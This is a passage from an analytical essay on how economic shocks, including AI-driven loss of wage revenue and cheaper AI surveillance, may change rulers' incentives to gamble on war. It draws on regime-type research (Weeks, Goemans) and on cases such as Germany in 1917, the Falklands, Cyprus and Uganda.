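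The benefits of surveillance may not last. Chen and Zhan studied two pilot surveillance projects in China that coincided with national social surveys. They argue that constant monitoring makes people follow the rules at first, but the effect weakens as they get used to being watched and learn what they can get away with. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* also warns against assuming that AI simply strengthens autocracies, and treats China as the strongest test.

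When surveillance becomes cheaper, a government may choose to redistribute less money. PoliSciData's *Digital Surveillance Shifts Authoritarian Tactics* summarises a study of Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance at different times. Surveillance led to more targeted arrests and less redistribution. The proposed explanation is that better monitoring helps a government identify its radical opponents. Presumably it then has less need to spend money keeping everyone else content.

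Poor governments can buy these systems from abroad. Beraja and colleagues identified 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies. Steven Feldstein, who has tracked the global spread of AI surveillance, questions how much such systems can do now. But he warns, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), that autocracies are increasingly sharing their methods of suppressing discontent. If the systems work well enough, a ruler who mainly fears crowds may find repression cheaper just as payments become harder to afford, which would make war less tempting.

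### When the state doesn't need its workers

A government that relies on taxing wages loses money if workers strike or emigrate, so it has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. Some rulers already have an income, usually from oil, that hardly depends on their citizens' work. AI could give others a similar income if machines did most of the work and the government taxed or owned them.

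Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from wages and 20% from AI companies. A strike by half the workforce costs it 40% of its revenue. If AI reverses the proportions, the same strike costs it only 10%. The workers have then lost most of their power to threaten the ruler. The ruler also gains less from educating them or treating their illnesses, and so has less reason to look after them.

A ruler funded by AI revenue might have less need for a war to distract the public, but workers who opposed a war might no longer be able to do much to stop it by striking.

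The change could also make a coup more attractive. In the example, plotters who expected half the workforce to strike against them could count on revenue of 60 before the change and 90 after it. They would need the loyalty of the people who guard and run the data centres, but not that of millions of employees. The ruler would then have less to fear from a general strike and more to fear from a few officers or engineers. Chiozza and Goemans linked the danger of forcible removal to more international crises, so the change wouldn't necessarily make the ruler more peaceful.

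The argument doesn't apply equally everywhere. In a democracy, people without jobs still have votes, regardless of where the government gets its money. Countries without large AI companies may never earn much from AI. Even a country that eventually does may go through several lean years first, and its government could fall during them.

### Who watches the security chief?

Facial recognition can pick out a known activist in a crowd, but it is much less useful against generals, who have good reasons to meet and can discuss a coup in their own offices. The ruler could record their calls and track their cars, but would need someone to run the system. That person could leave friends out of the reports, or use the recordings to find other officers unhappy enough to join a plot.

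Tracking grid workers solves a much easier version of this problem, because their managers only need to know whether they are on patrol. A ruler could set up a second agency to watch the first, but this is expensive, and the two agencies might conspire to remove the ruler. AI might eventually do more of the watching without human staff, but somebody would still have to maintain it and control access to it.

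AI surveillance is likely to help rulers most against protests and least against coups. A ruler who feels safe from the public may also neglect to share money with it, and then have no popular support if the security chief turns disloyal.

### Leaving safely

A leader who can retire safely has much less reason to gamble on a war. For the dictator in the earlier example, war was worth 3, peace 2 and a comfortable exile 6. If exile is offered before any coup, and a broken guarantee means prison or death (worth 0), the dictator should accept when the guarantee has more than a 50 per cent chance of holding. At 40 per cent, exile is worth only 2.4, so war looks better.

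A foreign host's guarantee of safety can be more believable than the opposition's, because the new government can't easily reach someone in exile. Idi Amin, the former dictator of Uganda, lived in Saudi Arabia until his death in 2003. But hosts can change their minds. Charles Taylor resigned as president of Liberia in 2003 and moved to Nigeria, which agreed to hand him over in 2006. An international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison. A ruler who remembers Taylor may doubt any offer of exile.

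Prosecuting Taylor gave some justice to the victims of the war, and it may discourage other leaders from committing similar crimes. But it also makes leaving office more dangerous for rulers who have already committed them. Governments that want to prevent a war may have to choose between punishing such rulers and offering them safety if they step down.

The ruler's departure doesn't protect subordinates. Police commanders who carried out killings may expect prison under a new government, and they may find no foreign state willing to take them in. They could stop the ruler from leaving, or press for a war that the ruler alone would not have chosen. A workable deal might need to cover dozens of people, and the opposition would find a large amnesty harder to accept than one person's exile.

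### A government with weapons and no money

A ruler is most likely to run out of alternatives to war when several problems combine. The country has lost the export income that funded its government, can't borrow, and has tax offices too weak to raise money from other sources. Its police are unpaid or answer to the people the ruler fears most, so better surveillance cameras would make little difference. It also has a land dispute with a neighbour, and the army would never forgive the ruler for giving up the land. The ruler has committed crimes that make any offer of exile hard to trust.

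A government also needs armed forces that could plausibly gain something by fighting, which rules out many of the poorest states. The most likely country to risk war is one that was doing fairly well until recently and spent the proceeds on weapons. The ruler in the opening scenario is close to this position, although a loan or a believable offer of exile could still make war unnecessary.

If no such offer comes, waiting lowers a ruler's chances of winning a war. An army without money can fight for a while with the fuel, spare parts and ammunition it already has, but these run down and trained soldiers leave for other work. A ruler who expects to have a usable army for only another six months has a reason to attack soon.

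## How personalist rule and institutional checks change the decision

Two rulers who both face an empty treasury and a restless army may decide differently about war because their regimes differ. In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments, the security forces and policy, and no party or officer corps can check that person. In an institutionalized regime, which need not be a democracy, established bodies can constrain the leader and replace them through known procedures. The kind of regime affects how likely the leader is to fall, what happens to them afterwards, and who can stop a war.

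These effects can work against each other. A party committee that can vote out its leader makes the job less secure, which might encourage the leader to risk war. But the committee can also forbid the war, and it may let the leader retire in peace, as the Soviet leadership did with Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. A personalist ruler is harder to remove but has much more to fear from removal, and can attack without anyone's permission.

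### What happens to leaders after they fall

Debs and Goemans studied leaders who lost office between 1919 and 2004. Within a year, 41 per cent of the nondemocratic leaders had suffered exile, prison or a violent death, compared with 7 per cent of the democratic leaders.

Much of that gap may come from how leaders lose power. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 8 per cent of leaders who left office by regular removal suffered one of these punishments, against 80 per cent of those who left by forcible removal. If those rates applied everywhere, a group in which 46 per cent of leaders fell by force would have a punishment rate of

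0.54 × 8% + 0.46 × 80% = 41%

which matches the figure for nondemocratic leaders. The two sets of data differ, so this is only a rough check. Still, a dictator who loses a party vote may be nearly as safe as a prime minister who loses an election.

Leaders who fall by force are exiled much more often than they are killed, at least in South America. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), a published debate about why dictators go to war, Goemans reports that 52 per cent of the South American leaders who fell by force between 1945 and 1982 went into exile, 15 per cent went to prison and 2 per cent died. Fully truncated punishment may therefore be rare, because a ruler who expects exile after a coup could still lose a great deal in a war.

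Debs and Goemans also found that the result of a war significantly affected how long autocrats stayed in office, but not how long democratic leaders did. Goemans's explanation is that voters weigh a war against everything else, while officers have a more direct interest in the result. In 1945, British voters removed Winston Churchill despite the victory over Germany. After a defeat, officers may expect a reorganization that ends their careers or a peace treaty that shrinks the army, so they have a reason to seize power first. After a victory, a plotter will struggle to convince other officers that enough people would join a coup.

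Civilian dictators fared better after leaving office than military officers or monarchs, and fought less. Debs and Goemans's theory predicts this, because leaders with less to fear from losing office are more willing to make concessions. But civilian dictators could also be more peaceful because the people around them dislike war.

### Weeks's four kinds of autocracy

Jessica Weeks developed that explanation in an article and a later book, *Dictators at War and Peace*. She classifies autocracies by whether insiders can remove the leader and whether civilians or military officers are in charge.

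| | Civilians in charge | Officers in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders can remove the leader | Machine (North Vietnam) | Junta (Argentina in the early 1980s) |
| Insiders can't remove the leader | Boss (Iraq under Saddam Hussein) | Strongman (Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser) |

In a machine, a civilian regime not dominated by one person, senior colleagues can remove a leader who loses a war, so the leader avoids wars that look hard to win. Officers in a junta can also remove the leader, but they have less faith in diplomacy and can benefit from larger military budgets. Bosses and strongmen, who lead personalist regimes, have no colleagues able to remove them. According to Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, personalist regimes also tend to bring to power people who are willing to use force.

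Her data on militarized disputes, which include threats as well as the use of force, mostly fit this account. Bosses and strongmen started disputes significantly more often than machines and democracies did, while machines were no more aggressive than democracies. Juntas also started more disputes than machines. According to Peceny and Butler's *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (2004), earlier research had also found that single-party regimes were somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies and that personalist dictatorships were more prone to conflict.

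Mukhametov (2026), in *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule*, examined who started 38 conflicts between states from 1946 to 2007. Personalist dictatorships generally started more of them than military governments did. Among military governments, officers who ruled alone started more than collective juntas, which Mukhametov attributes to the checks that junta members place on one another. These counts may partly reflect how common each kind of regime was. Weeks's data contain 584 years of strongman rule and only 294 of junta rule, so strongmen would start about twice as many wars even if both were equally aggressive. Weeks allows for this by comparing rates.

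Military rule may also be a result of danger abroad. If officers are more likely to take power in countries with hostile neighbours, their governments will fight more often even if officers are no keener on war than civilians. Mukhametov found that the conflicts military governments started were associated with territorial disputes, which fits this explanation. In the roundtable, the political scientist Alex Weisiger thinks Weeks has a reasonable answer to this problem but finds her evidence on juntas the least convincing part of the book. Juntas lost three of the eight wars in her data, and four of the eight involved Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. If Japan's four wars count as one long defeat, juntas lost three of five, a record about as bad as that of personalist rulers.

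The finding on machines could reflect communist ideology, since more than 60 per cent of the machine years belong to communist states. Communist leaders who believed that history was on their side might have avoided risky wars for that reason alone. But Weisiger ran a preliminary check and found that the peaceful pattern came mainly from non-communist machines such as Mexico and Tanzania.

Most autocracies don't fit any of Weeks's four types. The types together cover 2,053 country-years between 1945 and 2000, while 1,446 belong to other stable autocracies, such as the Gulf monarchies and Iran, and 1,475 to new or unstable regimes. An AI economic shock would probably increase the number of unstable regimes, and Weeks's typology is least informative about how those behave.

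A regime can also change type. Weeks generally counts China after 1976 as a machine, and Dan Reiter, who introduces the roundtable, infers from this that China would be unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. But China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping has held the top post longer than either of the two previous leaders. If Xi's colleagues can no longer remove him, the reassuring evidence about machines may not apply to China.

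### Whether safe or desperate rulers take the risk

Weeks argues that personalist rulers fight because defeat rarely costs them their jobs. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) identified a different group of gamblers among leaders who were already losing a war and had to decide whether to stop. The book *War and Punishment* (Goemans, 2000) applies the argument to the First World War.

In this theory, the leaders who gamble run mixed regimes, which keep part of the population out of power but can't repress all their opponents. A full dictator can use repression to survive a moderate defeat. A democratic leader will probably lose office after one, but can leave unharmed. The leader of a mixed regime is likely to lose office and also suffer exile, prison or death, which is much the same fate a disastrous defeat would bring.

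Suppose, for illustration, that keeping office is worth 10 to a leader, a safe retirement 5 and punishment 0. Fighting on gives a 20 per cent chance of victory and an 80 per cent chance of a disaster for which any leader would be punished.

| | Accept a moderate defeat | Fight on |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic leader | 5 | 2 |
| Full dictator | 10 | 2 |
| Leader of a mixed regime | 0 | 2 |

Only the leader of the mixed regime prefers to fight on. Goemans found that wars lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides when a mixed regime was losing.

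That finding applies to a leader at peace only if an economic crisis, like a moderate defeat, makes the leader expect removal and punishment unless something changes. Chiozza and Goemans's 2011 results on the start of international crises do point in the same direction, since the danger of forcible removal made more difference in mixed regimes than in autocracies.

If Weeks is right, personalist rulers are dangerous even in good times, and an AI economic shock that leaves them secure need not make them more dangerous. Goemans's account instead implies that a shock could lead a previously cautious leader to gamble on war, especially in a country that is neither fully repressive nor fully democratic.

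Researchers could test the two theories by following the same rulers through years when their hold on power was secure and years when it was threatened. Weeks's theory predicts that a boss will start conflicts at about the same rate in both, while Goemans's predicts that conflicts will cluster when a coup looks likely. In the roundtable, Goemans objects that a theory about regime types can't explain why a regime whose type hadn't changed went to war in 1938 but not in 1933. Weeks agrees that researchers should add factors that change over time.

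Her strongest evidence against the gambling account is that personalist rulers were far more likely than constrained leaders to stay in office after a defeat. But the rulers most willing to fight may have been those who felt sure they would stay in office even if they lost, so their record may be a very poor guide to what happens to a ruler whose soldiers have gone unpaid for months.

Weeks and Goemans also disagree about General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's junta when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Goemans argues that Galtieri feared an overthrow by Admiral Jorge Anaya, a fellow junta member, and had reason to expect severe punishment afterwards. Galtieri did later go to prison, but Weeks replies that this happened only after democracy returned, and that he was sentenced for invading the islands, not for failing to invade them. She also found that deposed leaders of similar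 juntas seldom suffered severe punishment. Goemans's South American figures combine juntas with other regimes, so they don't settle how often junta leaders were severely punished.

Weeks also found no evidence that Galtieri thought the invasion was hopeless. But a gamble only has to be better for the leader than doing nothing. It would be more useful to know what Galtieri expected to happen to him if he left the islands alone. Private records from before the invasion could help show this, but his fate afterwards is weak evidence of what he feared.

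### When the army is the check

Officers who can stop a war can also demand one, and a civilian leader who fears a coup may go to war because refusing them would be more dangerous. In the roundtable, Alexander Downes points out that Weeks's peaceful machines depend on firm civilian control of the armed forces. Military actors carried out 260 of the 501 forcible removals whose method is known, yet juntas account for only about 14 per cent of autocratic years. Many coups must therefore have removed leaders who didn't answer to a junta.

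Downes gives Japan before the Second World War as an example. The army or the navy could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister or refusing to name one. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe was a civilian when Japan went to war with China in 1937, but he could not have stayed in office without the military's support. Weeks agrees, and classifies Japan in 1937 as a junta because officers had the power to remove the leader.

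Nasser's Egypt is harder to classify. Weeks treats Nasser as an unconstrained strongman, but Downes, drawing on work by Risa Brooks, describes him as unable to control his own military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Before the Six-Day War in 1967, Amer blocked Nasser's attempts to control officer appointments and sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him. Egypt lost badly. Nasser stayed in power, which fits Weeks's prediction that strongmen outlast their defeats, but he had to purge his rivals in the army to do so.

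An AI economic shock could make a machine behave more like a junta without a change of leader. If a government can no longer pay its soldiers, civilian ministers may start asking what the generals want before making any decision. The party could still formally veto a war, but doing so might provoke a coup. The fifth of the six conditions, that nobody stops the leader, therefore depends on what the officers want as well as whether they can refuse an order.

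### Rulers who hear little bad news

Personalist rulers may start wars because they misjudge the odds. Few people want to tell a dictator who jails critics that the army isn't ready. Goemans suggests that such a ruler may never receive information that contradicts his beliefs about an enemy, because he has surrounded himself with flatterers. Outsiders also know less about what the ruler wants, because few people take part in decisions. Both problems make it harder for two states to agree on a settlement they both prefer to war.

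Flattery can lead even a selfish ruler into a war that isn't worth the risk. In the earlier example of a dictator who was likely to fall, peace was worth 2 and war was worth 3, because war offered a 30 per cent chance of keeping an office worth 10. Suppose the true chance is only 10 per cent, but advisers have persuaded the dictator that it is 30. The dictator chooses war, which is really worth only 1, but would have chosen peace with honest advice.

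Spying on rivals at home can make this worse. In Egypt before the 1967 war, Amer controlled the intelligence agencies, which were so busy watching Nasser and his allies that they learned little about the Israeli army.

Rulers who fear a coup weaken their own armies. They replace able officers with loyal ones, split the forces into competing units, stop neighbouring units from communicating and allow little realistic training. These measures make a coup harder to organize, but they also reduce the army's chances of winning a war. The rulers most at risk from their officers may therefore be the least likely to achieve a military success that would keep them in power. A ruler who doesn't realize how much these measures have weakened the army may still attack.

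The same fears can distort generals' decisions during a war. *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) models a general who receives a signal about whether conditions favour an attack. A competent general always reads the signal correctly, while an incompetent one does no better than a coin toss. The ruler doesn't know whether the general is competent, and decides after the battle whether to replace them.

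Generals have good reason to act on what they know if dismissal brings only retirement, but they may ignore what they know if it brings prison or death. A general whom the ruler rates above possible replacements avoids decisive battles, even promising ones, because a defeat could ruin that reputation. A general with a poor reputation attacks even in bad conditions, because holding back would lead to dismissal. A first defeat can therefore lead to reckless attacks and further defeats. Kedziora and Stone illustrate the argument by contrasting Hitler's and Churchill's relations with their generals.

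In the model, the general gambles for survival even if the ruler prefers caution. Autocrats are more likely to have this problem because no court or parliament can hold them to a promise to treat dismissed generals humanely.

This makes it hard to infer a ruler's motives from the results of wars. Weeks found that bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than democracies to lose the wars they fought, but rulers with dishonest advisers or purged armies could lose that often without knowingly gambling. Few personalist regimes leave records that can show what a ruler heard before deciding to fight. Saddam Hussein's is an exception, because American forces captured recordings of his meetings after the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

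### Elected leaders who fear prosecution

Most elected leaders can expect a safe retirement, but one who has taken bribes or broken the constitution may expect a trial. The prime minister in the earlier example had a 20 per cent chance of keeping an office worth 10 in peace, and otherwise a quiet retirement worth 6. War, with a 30 per cent chance of keeping office, was worth 3. Suppose that losing office in peace might now lead to prison, worth 0. If q is the chance of prison, peace is worth

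0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 × (1 − q)

and war is still worth 3. The prime minister prefers war only if q is above about 79 per cent. If war offered a 50 per cent chance of keeping office, a 38 per cent chance of prison would be enough. A leader with a good lawyer and a slow court system may well face less risk than that.

A democracy that is losing its checks may be most dangerous when it has lost only some of them. If the courts are still independent, they can convict a leader who leaves office, which gives the leader a reason to stay. If parliament and the senior officers have already lost their independence, there may be nobody who can stop the leader from provoking a neighbour. The leader then resembles the ruler of a mixed regime in Goemans's theory, who has enough power to start a conflict but not enough to be safe after losing office.

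Such a leader usually has safer options than war, such as appointing friendly judges, passing an immunity law or negotiating a pardon. The leader might also use an emergency at home as an excuse to delay an election. These options carry little risk of military defeat, though using them may add to the crimes the leader could later be prosecuted for.

Chiozza and Goemans find that leaders become more peaceful as regular removal from office approaches. A president who loses an election and then goes to prison has still been removed by regular means, but the finding comes mostly from leaders who had little to fear after leaving office. It may not hold for those who expect to go to prison.

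South Korea has jailed several former presidents, so its leaders have some reason to worry about being prosecuted after they leave office. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Prosecutors later charged him with sending drones over Pyongyang that October to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for the decree. Yoon denied the charge. Fear of prosecution may not have been his motive, and North Korea did not attack. Soldiers entered the parliament building to enforce martial law, but members gathered inside and voted to end it within hours of the declaration.

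## Historical governments that gambled, and ones that did not

Minutes, letters and diaries sometimes show what a ruler was thinking, which counts of crises can't do. These records make it possible to ask the same four questions about each case.

1. Was forcible removal likely before the decision?
2. Do records show the leader reasoning from that danger?
3. Did the leader know that the action risked a large war?
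4. Does another explanation fit as well?

A clear gamble for resurrection would give the answers yes, yes, yes and no. Germany in 1917 comes closest.

### Germany, 9 January 1917

By the end of 1916 Germany's leaders expected to lose the First World War. According to Goemans and Fey, German leaders had decided as early as November 1914 that they couldn't beat Britain, France and Russia while the three stayed allied. Their major attack at Verdun failed in 1916. General Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had "seemed inevitable" if the war went on.

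A compromise peace frightened them too. In the last election before the war, the Social Democrats had become the largest party in parliament, with 110 seats. The emperor, the generals and the landowners thought political reform would end their own privileges, so they planned to reward workers for their sacrifices with the profits of victory instead. Officials drew up schemes to settle "reliable" Germans on conquered land. They also hoped to make the enemy pay for the war, because they expected higher taxes to cause unrest. Generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned that an "insufficient peace", which brought the people nothing but taxes, would bring down the monarchy.

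On 18 December 1916, US President Woodrow Wilson asked every warring government for its terms. David Lloyd George, Britain's new prime minister, replied the next day with a demand for "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". The main guarantee was the removal of Prussia's military caste, so Germany's rulers could get peace only by accepting their own downfall. Lloyd George could take this hard line because his generals expected to win and his government was preparing a law that would more than double the electorate, which gave it something to offer British workers besides conquests.

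Germany's remaining option was unrestricted submarine warfare, sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, including those of neutral countries. This could leave Britain short of supplies and force it to negotiate, but if it failed, it would probably bring the United States into the war. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed it as an all-or-nothing bet that risked Germany's existence.

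Bethmann Hollweg gave way because he had no other plan. In the spring, conservatives asked him how he would get an acceptable peace without submarines, and he pointed to Verdun. When they asked again in the autumn, he had no answer. A member of parliament wrote in his diary on 20 December that the chancellor would soon lose his post unless he yielded. When Bethmann Hollweg asked the naval staff what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked him where he thought Germany would be by the autumn if it did not use its submarines, and suggested it would be exhausted and begging for peace.

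The military leaders expected the campaign to bring the United States into the war. "We count upon war with America", Hindenburg said at a meeting with Ludendorff and the head of the naval staff on 8 January. The emperor approved the campaign the next day. It began on 1 February, and the United States declared war in April.

This is unusually good evidence that leaders knew how large the risk was. The evidence that they were thinking about their own removal is less direct. In the final discussions they talked mostly about defeat and a "reasonable" or "sensible" peace. Goemans and Fey connect those phrases to revolution through the wider debate about what Germany had to gain from the war. The chancellor's own fate was also much milder than a revolution, since he retired to his estate after the generals forced him out in July 1917.

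Goemans and Fey consider two rival explanations. One is that Germany was signalling its resolve, but it had already started unrestricted submarine campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain would have learned little from a third. The other is that Germany doubted its enemies would keep to a peace treaty. But its leaders were willing, against the army's wishes, to restore Belgium on conditions, even though this would have made Germany harder to defend. In exchange they wanted their colonies back, which would have helped the economy but been of little use in a future war.

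A simpler explanation is harder to dismiss: any government facing near-certain defeat, with no tolerable peace on offer, might try a long shot for the country's sake. The best evidence against it is that Germany raised its demands in December 1916, mainly to placate its own population. Leaders who only wanted to save the country from defeat would have had reason to ask for less. Fear of unrest therefore explains Germany's peace terms better than its submarine campaign, which a patriotic government with no fear of revolution might also have launched.

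The revolution came in November 1918, after the defeat, but Germany's rulers fared better than they had feared. The emperor lived in the Netherlands until 1941, and German voters elected Hindenburg president in 1925. Leaders may gamble to avoid a fate that would be less harsh than they expect.

### Argentina, 1982

Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain on 2 April 1982 is the textbook diversionary war. *Logics of War* (Weisiger, 2013) describes a military regime that had killed as many as 30,000 of its citizens, failed to control inflation and begun to split. Its officers ousted the president in December 1981 and installed General Leopoldo Galtieri. Parties and trade unions were pressing for civilian rule. The junta also expected an unfavourable result in a dispute with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel. The Falklands, which most Argentines believed were rightfully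 theirs, looked like its best chance of success.

Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen (2001), in *The Origins of the South Atlantic War*, point out that the fleet had sailed on 28 March and that an admiral had asked for an invasion plan in December. This rules out the crudest version of this story, that the junta invaded to distract people from a large union protest on 30 March. They also ask why a junta that wanted the public's affection would beat up protesters while its ships were at sea. Weisiger accepts the dates, but replies that the pressure on the regime had been building for many months.

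Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019), in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*, go further, using testimony that Argentina declassified in 2012. In December 1978, when the economy was recovering and the country had just won the football World Cup, the regime sent forces to seize the Beagle Channel islands and turned back only because of a storm and the Pope's mediation. It was evidently willing to risk war while it was popular. In 1982 it prepared no propaganda campaign, and the economy minister learned of the landing only afterwards. The 1982 evidence is weaker, since a surprise attack requires secrecy.

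The testimony also points to a different domestic motive. In 1978 the navy had proposed taking the Falklands, but the other two members of the junta voted against it. Historians cited by Schenoni and colleagues say Galtieri agreed to the navy's plan in exchange for its support for his presidency. If so, he was trying to satisfy an admiral rather than the public, which fits Goemans's view that he feared his naval colleague Jorge Anaya but doesn't show how severe a punishment he expected.

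*Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands* treats the junta as unable to repress its opponents. Schenoni and colleagues disagree, because the police easily crushed the protest of 30 March. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen likewise argue that years of terror had enabled the junta to govern without being liked.

Fravel chose this war because diversionary theory should explain it easily, so a failure here gives reason to doubt the theory elsewhere. He found surprisingly little support for diversion and concluded that the theory may not hold widely. But he tested a theory about public unrest, so his findings may not rule out a bargain between two officers.

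Historians also disagree about whether the junta knew it was risking a war. Weisiger thinks the junta expected Britain to give in. Britain kept fewer than fifty marines on the islands, planned to retire the only armed ship in the area and had been willing to discuss sovereignty. Argentina had no military plan beyond the landing and soon began sending soldiers home. Galtieri said near the end of the war that he had judged a British reaction "scarcely possible".

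Schenoni and colleagues reply that at least six intelligence reports between 1979 and 1981 warned of a substantial British response. The planners testified after the defeat, when they had reason to stress their own warnings. But a staff paper of 23 March, written before the invasion, listed six possible British reactions, only one of which was to do nothing. Both accounts could be true if the staff wrote good warnings and the three men in charge ignored them.

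After the landing, the junta had much less excuse for not knowing that Britain would fight. President Ronald Reagan had telephoned Galtieri on 1 April to warn him that it would, and Britain announced its task force two days later. The junta then turned down several compromises in the roughly four weeks before serious fighting began. Weisiger argues that it refused because huge crowds had celebrated the invasion, and giving the islands back would have brought down the regime. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen doubt this. An admiral was telling sailors in mid-April that Argentina would have to concede something, and the other members of the junta might have saved themselves by sacrificing Galtieri.

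The Argentine leaders' decisions in late April therefore look more like a gamble for resurrection than their decisions in January. They may have blundered into a war and then refused to leave it, like the leaders in Downs and Rocke's theory.

Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen instead attribute the original decision to a narrowing military gap between the two countries, which gave Argentina its first reasonable chance of winning. But Britain had announced further cuts to its forces, so Argentina would have done better to wait. Schenoni and colleagues offer a psychological explanation, that people take bigger risks to recover a loss than to make an equal gain. Argentine schoolbooks taught that neighbours and foreign powers had dismembered the country. But Britain had held the islands since 1833, so a sense of loss can't by itself explain why Argentina acted in 1982. In March that year, a quarrel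 over Argentine scrap-metal workers on South Georgia, another disputed island, made the junta fear that British reinforcements were on the way, so it brought the invasion forward.

### Why such wars tend to end quickly

Weisiger argues that a leader can start a war that harms the country's interests more easily than continue one. To continue it, the leader has to persuade other people that the war is worth fighting, and bad news from the front makes this harder. A diversionary war is especially difficult to sustain because it is meant to attract public attention, which makes it hard to hide how the war is going.

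Argentina's forces on the islands surrendered on 14 June. Galtieri considered fighting on, and Argentina could have kept up air attacks that made the islands very expensive to hold. He called a crowd to the main square in Buenos Aires to build support, but the crowd accused the commanders of betraying the soldiers, and police dispersed it. The armed forces then replaced him.

Weisiger contrasts this with France's war in southern Turkey from 1919 to 1921. A small group of colonial enthusiasts in the French government wanted the territory, most of the public didn't, and officials kept news of the fighting out of Paris. The war lasted two years because few people in France knew much about it, which was possible only while the war stayed small.

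According to this theory, wars that serve only the leader can be long or intense, but not both. That is somewhat reassuring, since Weisiger calculates that the 10 per cent of wars that were both long and intense caused 86 per cent of battle deaths over the past two centuries. But the limit holds only if somebody can remove the leader or refuse to fight, and it takes effect slowly. Argentines turned against the Falklands War once they had lost it, which would be too late in a crisis that could turn nuclear within days.

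### Greece, Turkey and Cyprus, 1974

Greece's military rulers backed a coup in Cyprus on 15 July 1974, hoping to bring the island under their control. They were weak at home. The army had crushed a student uprising in Athens the previous November, and days later Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis had overthrown the existing dictator. Prices were rising fast. Union with Cyprus was an old national cause that might have won the regime some support.

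Ioannidis also had a reason to act that was unrelated to Greek politics. In early July the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios, demanded that Greece withdraw the officers who commanded his National Guard. If Ioannidis had agreed, he would have lost his main source of power on the island. He knew that Turkey might respond, because it had come close to invading in 1964 and 1967. But American pressure had helped stop it both times, and he seems to have expected Washington to do so again.

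This time Turkey invaded. Its troops began landing at 5.45 a.m. on 20 July, and Prime Minister Bülent Ecevit announced the operation on the radio 45 minutes later (Meyer 2000, *Policy Watershed*). The Greek army's mobilization was chaotic, and its senior commanders did not want to fight Turkey. Within days they invited civilian politicians to take over. Ioannidis later received a life sentence and died a prisoner in 2010. As in Argentina, officers ended both the gamble and the regime, but here they did so before Greece and Turkey had gone to full-scale war.

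Turkey's invasion of Cyprus was Fravel's other easy test, and he again found little support for diversion. The timing counts against it because the crisis began with a coup that Ecevit had not arranged. Turkey claimed a right to intervene under a 1960 treaty, and Ecevit first flew to London to ask Britain to act jointly. He had some reason to fear the army, which had hanged a former prime minister in 1961, but there is no good evidence that this fear drove him to invade. Victory made him popular but did not keep him in power. He resigned in September, hoping for an early election, but the other parties refused to hold one.

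### Uganda, 1978

Idi Amin was in more immediate danger than any other leader considered here. In April 1978 he publicly denounced his vice-president, finance minister, army chief and police chief, according to the Ugandan news magazine The Independent. Some months later at least four senior officers told him to step down, then fled to join a mutiny in the Simba Battalion. Time's *An Idi-otic Invasion* reported that in early October rebel soldiers angry about the failing economy ambushed Amin at his lodge in Kampala, and that he escaped with his family by helicopter.

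Loyal troops chased the mutineers south, and the fighting spilled into Tanzania. Amin claimed that Tanzania had invaded, and at the end of October his army occupied a strip of Tanzanian territory. According to Time, he was trying to disguise the mutiny and divert attention from it. Some accounts add that he sent units he distrusted across the border to keep them too busy to overthrow him, which would be a case of fighting for survival.

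It isn't certain that Amin chose the war. A ruler who has lost control of his army may end up in a war without deciding on one. The Citizen's *The 1978 war that pushed Idi Amin out of presidency* quotes a lieutenant who said he had led three tanks across the border. By his account, a lieutenant-colonel attacked on his own initiative and called in reinforcements without telling Amin. Yoweri Museveni, who fought against Amin and later became president, also doubted that there was a plan. The lieutenant was speaking 37 years later and had reason to blame a superior, but there are no minutes or letters like Germany's to check his story against.

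Amin could also have expected a smaller war. African governments had agreed to respect one another's sovereignty, so he might have thought that Tanzania would push his troops back and stop at the border. Tanzania's army instead went on to Kampala, which fell in April 1979. *The Uganda–Tanzania War, the Fall of Idi Amin* (Roberts, 2014) describes how Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, first hid the invasion of Uganda and later justified it. Most African leaders were privately glad that Amin was gone.

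### The Depression, with and without war

Japan is the obvious case of economic collapse followed by aggression. After 1929, American demand for silk slumped, silk prices fell by more than half, and many farming families became destitute. In September 1931, officers of the Japanese garrison in Manchuria, in north-east China, blew up a stretch of railway, blamed the Chinese and overran the region.

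The officers in Manchuria who started the fighting had no national office to lose. The leaders in danger were the ministers in Tokyo, who faced plots and assassins and tried to limit the campaign. The cabinet fell in December, and naval officers murdered the next prime minister in May 1932. The officers in Manchuria had wanted the region's coal and iron, and a stronger position against the Soviet Union, since before the slump. Hard times made their cause more popular and the politicians easier to push aside.

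The timing of the larger wars that followed also fits badly with economic desperation as their cause. Japan left the gold standard in December 1931, let its currency fall, spent heavily and recovered faster than most countries. It began its full-scale war with China in 1937, when its economy was booming. Goemans and Fey suggest that their theory might explain the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, but they don't test this, and Weisiger attributes the Pacific War to commitment problems. In Germany, the slump helped Hitler into office, but he went to war in 1939 with full employment and a firm hold on power. An economic shock can lead to war years later by changing who governs, even if no leader gambles during the shock.

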